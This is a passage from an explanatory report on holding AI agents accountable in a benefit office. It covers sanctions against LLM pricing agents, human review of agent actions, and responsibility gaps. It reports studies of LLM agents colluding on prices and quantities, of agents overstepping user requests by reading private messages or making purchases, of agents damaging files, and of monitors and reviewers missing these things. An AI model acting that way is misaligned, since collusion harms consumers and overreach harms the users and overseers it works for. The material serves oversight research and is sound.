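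The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself. Only nine of the 90 runs had no enforcement action. Over all the runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. It turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

### How far the result carries

The experiment has a circularity because two of the Oracle's four signals, concentration and specialisation, are also the basis of the tiers. Firms that followed the notices' advice to diversify across products automatically scored lower, whether or not they competed.

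In Lin and colleagues' market, both firms could make 30 units of each product. The price would be $70, as when they divide the market, and each would earn $1,500, more than under competition. The outcome measure would record no collusion (tier 0) because neither firm specialises or dominates a product, though the Oracle might notice that the quantities were suspiciously similar. Average total profit did fall from $79,829 with no rules to $66,815 with sanctions, which suggests the sanctions had some real effect, though fines may account for part of the fall.

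The design of the comparison also favoured the sanctions. The researchers tried several versions of the penalties, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best on a second family of models. They then fixed the settings and collected new data, which guards against selecting lucky runs. But the final runs used the same kind of market, and the paper reports no similar search for the best wording of the ban. Firms under sanctions also received far more guidance than firms under the ban, and no regime gave them the notices without the fines. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the guidance.

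Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, unequal information and new competitors, and that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. No people took part, so nobody could appeal against a fine or persuade a colleague to ignore one. Differences between agents may matter too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more reason to undercut its partner. The mixed pairs in the Cournot experiment colluded about as much as the others, but two different models may be equally patient.

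Two experiments with firms that set prices instead of quantities gave mixed results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With no regulator, one prompt produced a score of 0.569. Adding a warning about monitoring reduced it to 0.242, and deducting penalties from profit reduced it to 0.080. The ranking matches the Cournot experiment, although the warning helped more here. Garra ran each condition only seven times on a single model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

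Garra's results also show how much instructions can matter. A second prompt encouraged the agents to experiment and reminded them that a price below their competitor's usually sells more. With this prompt and no regulator, the score was −0.166, which means prices were slightly below the competitive level. Changing the task description thus did more than the penalties did. An office should therefore check whether its own instructions are causing the problem before it adds sanctions. An agent whose instructions emphasise clearing claims quickly may split payments less often if they also mention what a wrong payment costs.

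*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) is less encouraging about both bans and fines. It tested a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. With a prompt to maximise profit, the average price was $1.67. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised it to $1.90, but profits fell because the firms priced badly, so anyone who looked only at profits would have thought the ban was working. Similar bans were more effective with GPT-5.4, so bans may not fail with newer models as they did in the Cournot experiment.

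In the same paper, a language model also had the job of fining the firms. Its fines had only a minor effect, and collusion remained. These fines were a few percent of profit, whereas the Cournot fines began at 35%.

### How large a fine has to be

Whether a fine deters an agent depends on how likely the agent is to pay it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the condition for deterrence as *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability that a breach leads to a sanction, *S* is the size of the sanction and Δ*π* is the gain from the breach.

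Suppose an agent gains 100 by breaking a rule and has a 25% chance of being detected. A fine of 400 has an expected cost of 0.25 × 400 = 100, which cancels the gain, so the fine must be above 400 to deter. With a fine of 300, the agent still gains 25 on average. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 50%, any fine above 200 is enough.

False alarms raise the fine needed to deter violations. If they also lead to fines for 5% of agents that obeyed the rule, obeying reduces an agent's risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 100 ÷ 0.20 = 500.

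This calculation helps explain why the two sets of fines had such different effects. In Lin and colleagues' market, dividing the products adds about $356 to a firm's profit each round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters if the chance of paying it is above about 57%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough. In the DeepSeek-R1 market, collusion accounted for about 18% of each firm's profit. A fine of a few percent could not have removed that gain even if it had followed every breach.

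The size of a fine should also depend on the harm. Garra based the penalties on a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A flat £400 penalty for breaking the payment cap would have a similar weakness, because the penalty would be the same for a payment of £5,000 as for one of £600.

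All of this assumes that the fine reduces something the agent is trying to increase. The Cournot agents were instructed to maximise profit, and the fines came out of profit, so the sanctions depended on the agents following that instruction, which they did. Garra's agents did not know the penalty formula, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The penalties could still influence them because they saw their profits fall.

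The benefit office's payment agent does not pursue profit. If its goal is to clear claims, a £400 fine won't change its behaviour, even if the office deducts the money from an account in the agent's name. Deducting 400 from its count of cleared claims might work, but only if the agent can learn of the penalty and connect it with what it did. The Cournot agents could do this because they kept notes and received a notice every round. If the payment agent starts each claim with no memory of the last, the office would have to put the notice in its instructions or retrain it. Blocking the payment is simpler for most breaches of the payment cap.

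The vendor, by contrast, does pursue money. If checking a flag properly costs the vendor £2 and the office audits one flag in ten, the office needs to charge the vendor more than £20 for each unfounded flag it finds.

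## Making human review work

Many of the benefit office's controls, including the cap on payments and the fraud flags, protect tenants only if a caseworker notices what is wrong and can act on it. They protect almost nobody when caseworkers confirm refusals in batches on a Friday.

### The case for a human reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises these policies but explains their appeal. Software applies the same rules to every claim, which makes decisions consistent. But officials also have a duty to respond to individual circumstances, and no set of rules anticipates all of them. A caseworker who reads the mother's file can see that one month was unusually good, even if no rule covers irregular shifts. Policymakers hope that a reviewer will supply this judgement and catch the software's errors and biases. Many people also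 find it dehumanising when an algorithm judges them.

Companies have a more practical reason for human review. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research on industrial firms that had built capable experimental agents but could not put them to work because they had no way to verify the output. In many settings, a human reviewer was the only check that people trusted. Trust is also one of the hopes behind the EU's oversight duty, according to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind.

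Human review can be worth doing even if it misses most errors. If a wrong refusal can make a family lose its home, finding a third of the wrong refusals may justify many hours of work. A person may also notice a kind of error that nobody thought to test for.

### People who take advice from software

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that called for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. The policymakers behind them rarely cited evidence that oversight worked. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people could not reliably provide the oversight the documents described. He concluded that such policies may do harm by giving agencies false confidence in a faulty system.

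*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the caseworkers do.

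Whether combining people and AI improved accuracy depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, AI alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people alone with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. The AI also scored 73% at classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

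In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers. They found a similar gain over people alone (*g* = 0.53) and a similar shortfall against either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes the general pattern more credible.

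These experiments measured average performance, not how well review stops rare, serious errors, so they do not show that review is pointless. They suggest giving people the parts of a decision that they judge better than the software does. A caseworker who recalculated every entitlement by hand would probably add mistakes, but she may well be better than the agent at recognising an unusual income.

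One reason people fail to correct software is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 give an automation bias rate of about 7% across all assessments. The rate was higher among assessments where the advice was wrong, because the total also includes those where it was right.

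*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% among the American public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In both experiments, people recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's. The caseworkers see the agent's decision first, so they may be easier to sway.

### People who approve an agent's actions

People who review an agent's actions often have to answer a long series of requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session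 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to argue for making its own checker the default, but it did not report how many safe commands the checker would have blocked in the same test. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. Even so, the decline within a session should worry an office that gives each caseworker 50 claims in one sitting.

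*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about agents' permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

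Some experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it would not work for a refusal letter that has already reached a tenant.

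Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of supervising an agent on 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the participant. This group made fewer decisions but did no better, blocking 53.9%. The screen described each action in the same words for both groups, so the second group had no extra evidence to judge it by.

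A third group set rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the oversteps that came back to them. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

Some of the oversteps may have been welcome. For instance, 88% of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. Even excluding that action, the first group approved 32% of the oversteps and the second 40%.

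### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, divided into manageable sessions. The caseworkers could review ten flagged claims a day instead of 50 on a Friday. This would still take 100 hours a week across the office, but each caseworker would finish before her attention had faded much. Time pressure may also make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts short of time followed wrong advice about as often as they did without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth.

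She also needs to see the relevant evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products are a single line showing the raw command.

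Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured the effect of giving reviewers better evidence. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. Each of the study's 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

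| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

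Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it seems to have helped further, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points between the last two screens, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on several linked steps, the volunteers let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these screens. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and the volunteers had nothing at stake.

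A useful screen for the family's claim would have shown that the refusal was based on one month's income, with a link to the payslips. The Friday screen does not even show the reason for the flag.

The quality of review may also depend on what the office asks reviewers to judge. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users are clearly reading the plans, although they may reject many because they want something else. The benefit office could likewise have caseworkers approve the assessment agent's method for averaging irregular income before the agent applies it to hundreds of claims.

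Competence is harder to maintain. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, points out that organisations adopt AI to save their most skilled people's time, yet checking its output takes the same skills. Reviewers tend to scrutinise polished text less, and those who no longer do the work themselves slowly lose the ability to spot errors. Bara's framework is untested, though similar losses of skill are well known from aviation. He cites one remedy from guidance for software teams, a "manual day" without AI. Caseworkers could decide a few claims from scratch each week, and the office could also compare their decisions with the agent's. The cadets' low rate of automation bias may not be due to training, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

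A competent reviewer can still lack authority. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on public-sector AI contracts, argues that she must be able to suspend the system's output or decide differently. Caseworkers at the benefit office could decline to confirm a decision they are unsure about if the office let them keep payments going and extend the fourteen-day limit while they investigate, and if it stopped treating silence as agreement.

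Finally, she should not be worse off for refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. The office's appraisals count closed claims, so spending time on corrections also lowers her rating. The office could credit that time instead. A bonus for each correction would be a mistake, because it would give caseworkers a reason to overturn sound decisions.

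### How many errors the office would find

The number of errors caseworkers catch depends heavily on how the office uses their reviewing time. To take some invented figures, suppose the agents get 3% of the 4,000 weekly claims wrong, or 120. Reviewing every claim for six minutes would take 400 of the caseworkers' 444 hours. If a six-minute review catches 40% of errors, they would find 48.

Alternatively, a program could select the 400 claims most likely to be wrong. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 133 hours. If these claims contain half of the errors, or 60, and the caseworkers catch 80% of those, they again find 48 errors, but in a third of the time.

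The number of errors the caseworkers find depends on how well the claims are selected. If the selected claims contain a share *q* of all the errors, the caseworkers find 120 × *q* × 0.8 errors.

| Method | Share of errors among the reviewed claims | Errors found | Errors missed | Found per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all claims | 100% | 48 | 72 | 12 |
| Review a tenth, selected at random | 10% | 10 | 110 | 7 |
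| Review a tenth, weak selection | 30% | 29 | 91 | 22 |
| Review a tenth, fair selection | 50% | 48 | 72 | 36 |
| Review a tenth, strong selection | 80% | 77 | 43 | 58 |

Selective review finds more errors per hour than full review once the list contains about a sixth of the errors. But with a weak selection, the office would find fewer errors in total and might not notice, because nobody opens the files that contain the missed ones. To estimate *q*, the office also has to check some unselected claims.

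The existing fraud flags are a poor substitute for such a list. They cover 600 claims and are meant to find dishonest tenants, but the office itself made many of the 120 errors. A list designed for review might select claims that have irregular income or missing fields, or on which two agents disagree.

The 80% catch rate may be optimistic. Yan's second group blocked only about 54% of oversteps. At that rate, the caseworkers would catch 32 of the 60 errors they saw.

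Reviewers can also make correct decisions wrong, which is a serious problem when errors are rare. Full review covers 3,880 correct claims. If the caseworkers wrongly changed 2% of them, they would create about 78 errors while fixing 48. The selected list contains only 340 correct claims, so the same rate would create about seven errors. A rate of 2% is not especially pessimistic, since people with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study rejected 14% of the safe requests.

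### A second reviewer

Suppose a second caseworker also reviews all 4,000 claims, and each of the two misses 60% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so 43 of the 120 errors pass. If they miss the same errors, 72 pass and the second review has achieved nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, about 58 errors pass.

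Adding a second reviewer may also make the first less careful. If each caught only 25% of the errors because she relied on the other, and their chances of catching any given error were independent, about 68 errors would get past both, only slightly fewer than would get past one careful reviewer.

Two reviews of every claim would take 800 hours, almost twice what the caseworkers have, so the office may prefer AI checkers, but the formula applies to them too. Two checkers built on the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors, and with such a high correlation, the number of errors that pass will be closer to 72 than to 43. If the checkers also use the assessment agent's model, they will share its typical mistakes, and each may miss well over 60% of the errors.

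It is unclear how much using another company's model helps. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit their automated review and found high agreement, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models that raises the same concern.

People and software can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's checker let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped six of those 116, but would have stopped about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the checker's. Adding the testers' judgement to the checker's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

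Independence also depends on what the reviewers look at. Any checker that starts from the intake agent's income figure will inherit the error about the mother's good month, whichever model it uses. A less capable checker that reads the original payslips might find the error.

### Making the institution justify its review

Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer. The agency would publish its explanation and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

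Under this proposal, the benefit office would show the council how many planted errors its caseworkers find in a normal week. The current Friday routine would fail this test badly. The proposal also puts the question to people who, unlike caseworkers, can change staffing and contracts.

This proposal faces several objections. The evidence may come from the vendor, which has an interest in the result, and it goes out of date when the vendor releases a new version. Councillors who receive a long technical report may approve it much as the caseworkers approve refusals, for lack of time and expertise. Green's test could also favour the old system, since nobody had to prove that twelve caseworkers with less than seven minutes for each claim made good decisions, so the council should compare both systems' errors. These objections don't defeat the proposal, but they do mean that approval should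 expire and that the council needs independent advice.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on evidence that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that some will fail. He takes the idea from democratic theory, in which elections and courts build distrust of those in power into government and so give citizens better grounds for trusting it. He derives six principles from this, including that overseers should justify their decisions and serve limited terms.

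He also distinguishes oversight that is part of a decision from oversight that corrects one already made. At the benefit office, a caseworker confirming a proposed refusal would be taking part in the decision, but could only correct an award afterwards. The first kind needs stronger safeguards. The office could require a specific reason for each confirmed refusal and rotate the caseworkers who review proposed refusals.

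These safeguards take time. If writing a reason took five minutes, 400 reviews would need another 33 hours, and after a few weeks caseworkers might be copying many of the reasons. Close monitoring could also discourage corrections, as Bovens's warning about excessive control suggests. It would be unfair to distrust only the caseworkers, so the manager who decides how much time they have for reviews should have to justify that decision too.

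## Deciding who answers and who pays

If the refused family asks who is responsible, the caseworker who confirmed the refusal can blame the manager who gave her too little time. The manager can blame the vendor whose agent raised the flag, and the vendor can blame the office that acted on it.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, considered two common answers to the problem of many hands. One assigns responsibility to whoever is in charge, and the other assigns it to the group as a whole. He argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

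Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies these two tests to large organisations. In the caseworker's office, the software treats silence as agreement, so the refusal would have taken effect on Friday evening even if she had done nothing. She could therefore offer what Thompson calls the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and nobody is responsible. To avoid this, Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. By that standard, her confirmation was a cause of the refusal.

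She does better under the second test. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that somebody else set their options. At ten minutes a file, she could read 18 of her 50 files in three hours. It is fair to ask her why she read none, but not why she didn't read the 32 she had no time for.

The manager has a weaker excuse. Thompson requires only that an executive was in a position to know that a subordinate's kind of mistake was probable, not that the executive foresaw the particular mistake. The manager could have worked out that the caseworkers had about a third of the time they needed.

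Even a careful inquiry may leave some of the blame unassigned. Thompson accepts that individuals' faults often look small beside the damage an organisation does. In this case, everyone made a fairly ordinary mistake, but the family may lose its home.

### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises even when many people did something wrong, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a case in which perhaps nobody did. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control, so no person is responsible for what it does. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

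In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne recalls one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The system's maker might be able to prove that it will eventually perform well without being able to predict what it will do in a given situation. The assessment agent's tendency to refuse flagged claims is similar, since nobody at the benefit office chose it or knew about it.

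Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four gaps, because "responsibility" has several meanings.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame because they intended, foresaw or could have controlled the harm | Nobody chose the assessment agent's pattern of refusals |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A caseworker cannot tell a colleague why she and the agent refused a claim |
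| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | The director cannot tell the council how the vendor's agent picks claims to flag |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and who are able and motivated to do it | The engineers who built the assessment agent think only about processing time |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the first gap is older than AI, since bureaucracies and companies can also cause harm for which no individual deserves blame. The public accountability gap is particularly relevant to a benefit office, because digital systems move discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms and rarely face public scrutiny. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which they cite, describes contractors who ran welfare systems for American states and could not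 or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

Separating the gaps matters because closing one may leave the others open. If the vendor published how its fraud check works, the director could explain the flag to the council, but there might still be nobody to blame for it.

### Is the gap a problem?

Some philosophers think the gap doesn't exist or does no harm. Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They think society can accept the same of AI if designers keep failures as rare as technically feasible and limit the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes the point in dispute, which is whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for systems that learn, as engineers have for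 bridges.

An example from Cranefield and Oren shows how institutions usually set such standards. A city may maintain its storm drains for the heaviest rain expected in 20 years, but not for the heaviest expected in 100. After an extreme flood, it can defend that choice more easily if other cities do the same. An office that lets an agent refuse benefits has few comparable offices to point to, so for now it has to justify its standard with its own tests.

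Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry us much. Champagne, who criticises this view, quotes him as arguing that a careless or malicious manufacturer or operator remains blameworthy however autonomous the machine is. On this view, a gap can open only where nobody was careless, and people still have a reason to take care.

Champagne objects first that being able to assign responsibility is good, so being unable to must be bad, and that a gap that wasn't bad would be like a calamity that troubles nobody. This may be right, but it does not establish how bad a gap is compared with the machine's benefits. Second, he argues that no amount of care lets a manufacturer foresee what a truly autonomous machine will decide. He means machines with something like free will, which he says nobody has yet built.

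The office's agents are not machines of that kind. Nobody could have predicted this family's refusal, but the office could have measured how often the assessment agent was wrong, which is all that Thompson's standard for executives requires. On the known facts, the family's case is therefore mostly a problem of many hands. A true responsibility gap would remain only for errors that reasonable testing would have missed.

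*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second term suits the caseworkers, who have formal authority over refusals but very little control over them.

### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people usually hold someone responsible, often the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had limited control over a technical system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

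Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The automatic safety systems started, but a relief valve stuck open, and water drained away. A backup supply also failed because somebody had left a valve shut after a test two days earlier.

Nothing in the control room showed that this valve was shut, and the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

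Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described wider problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Elish points out that managers had ignored the faulty filters for weeks and told staff to test valves in a way that saved money, and that designers had built a control room that hid essential facts. She does not claim that the operators were blameless.

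Elish chose this accident and an airliner crash to illustrate her idea, so the two cases cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. But the conditions for one exist in the benefit office. Its system records which caseworker confirmed the refusal, and the minute on Friday when they did so. No comparable record links the manager to the shortage of time or the vendor to the bad flag, so anyone who investigates by reading the log will find the caseworker first.

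### Four ways to assign responsibility

An office can reduce this risk by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. In *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems*, Sommerville, Lock and Storer (2012) offer a method for this that they developed partly for civil emergencies, when police, rescue services and others must work together. They ask each holder of a duty what information they need, where it comes from, and what happens if it is late or wrong.

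People also interpret the same duty differently. In one of their examples, a university asks someone to arrange seminars. That person may think the job is only to find speakers, while everyone else assumes it includes booking the room. In the benefit office, "reviewing refusals" could mean checking that the agent followed the rules or that the family does not qualify.

The office can name one person as the accountable owner of each activity, as in the RACI matrix. A forum then knows whom to question. But an owner without power over staffing, software and contracts would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Thompson suggests appointing overseers who monitor the organisation's structure and either change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, they can be blamed even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster.

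He wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these qualities conflict. An overseer learns most from colleagues inside the organisation, and may become reluctant to criticise them.

*Responsibility by controllable step.* The office can instead ask each participant to answer for the steps they could control, given what they knew. This protects the caseworker from blame for a flag whose reason she never saw. It also reveals simple improvements, such as adding a field to the intake record for the number of months an income figure covers.

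*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a technical way to investigate harm in systems of many agents. Certificates record the authority and duties each agent received, and after a harmful event an audit traces its causes through the record of the agents' actions. The audit can show which step caused the harm, but people still have to judge how blameworthy each contribution was. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single end, so investigators might have to settle for a compromise between several assessments.

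*Collective responsibility.* The office can also answer as a single body. It has more money than any employee and can change its own procedures. Thompson points out that a court can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers count it as a moral agent. He objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible, because treating all its members alike either blames the innocent or excuses the careless.

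Thompson gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to single out individuals. One of its chairs later said that naming people would have destroyed the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks the omission made the report less useful to future decision-makers.

*Agents that give accounts.* Cranefield and Oren want agents to prepare for questions while they work. An agent would record the facts at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the result. Few people could read the whole record, so the agent would also have to select what matters for a particular question. The forum could then ask why the agent acted as it did and what it would have done in other circumstances. For example, the forum could ask whether the assessment agent would have paid the family if the income figure had covered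 twelve months.

This is a research agenda, and nobody has tested it as a complete system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives one reason for caution. It found that people around an agent often treat its owner as responsible, but that agents do not reliably behave as if they answered to that owner. The problem grows when agents trigger one another's actions.

The table compares what each approach contributes to the three phases of accountability.

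| Approach | Information | Debate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The forum knows whom to ask, though the owner may have to collect the facts | One person can speak about the whole process | The target is clear, but fair only if the owner had power over the causes |
| Controllable steps | The account covers what each participant knew and did | Each person can dispute their own part | Consequences match control, but may add up to less than the harm |
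| The organisation as a whole | The office holds most of the records and may choose what to release | Its representative may know little about the case | It can pay and reform, but careless individuals may escape |
| Agents that give accounts | Records are fast and detailed | An agent can answer questions, perhaps wrongly | People can correct or restrict the agent, but it cannot repay anyone |

The office can combine these approaches by paying as an organisation, putting a named person in charge of explaining, and examining the steps before it sanctions anyone. The agents' accounts are useful evidence for all of this, provided somebody checks them against other records.

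### Who answers for the family's refusal

Restoring the payment comes first, because the family should not have to wait for an inquiry. The other questions can take longer and go to different people.

| Actor | Forum | Question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named caseworker | The family | Does the household qualify, and why did the office refuse it? | Payment before the rent is due, with any arrears |
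| The director, for the office | The tribunal, if the family appeals | Was the refusal lawful? | A corrected decision |
| The director, for the office | The ombudsman | Was the procedure sound, and what did the mistake cost the family? | Compensation for late fees, and an apology |
| The director | The council | Why did nobody have the job of supervising the agents? | A new post of agent supervisor, and a search for other wrongly refused families |
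| The team manager | The director | Why did 100 hours of review get 36, and why does silence count as agreement? | More time or fewer flags, and no refusal without a review |
| The office's engineers | The director, and later the agent supervisor | Why did the record omit the number of months, and why does the assessment agent refuse most flagged claims? | A new field in the record, and retraining or narrower permissions |
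| The vendor | The office, under the contract | Why did one unusual month produce a flag? | A corrected fraud check, and payment for the caseworkers' lost time |
| The caseworker who confirmed the refusal | A manager from another team | What could she see, and how much time did she have? | None if she could not have reviewed the file; otherwise training or a warning |

In the last row, the caseworker answers to a manager from another team because her own manager would benefit from blaming her. The table has no row for the agents. They supply evidence to the people who answer for them, and those people's remedies include retraining or restricting the agents.

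Some of these remedies do not require finding anyone at fault. Cranefield and Oren describe a contractor who followed every safety regulation before an accident. A tribunal may clear the contractor and still recommend a new safety procedure. The office can likewise compensate the family and change the intake record even if it decides nobody deserves punishment.

Cranefield and Oren also warn that inquiries tend to leave organisations with more and more paperwork. If the office responded to this case by requiring a second signature on all 4,000 claims, it would delay many families to prevent an error that one extra field might have caught.

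The assignment depends on a contract that obliges the vendor to answer, and on a director willing to take questions about her own decisions. If the vendor or the director refuses, the family or the office may have to take legal action.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Organisations sometimes try to shift liability to their software, as an airline did in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a reduced bereavement fare. Its chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. A linked page on the website excluded applications after travel, and the airline refused to give him the reduction.

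Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal that decides small claims took this to mean that the airline considered the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

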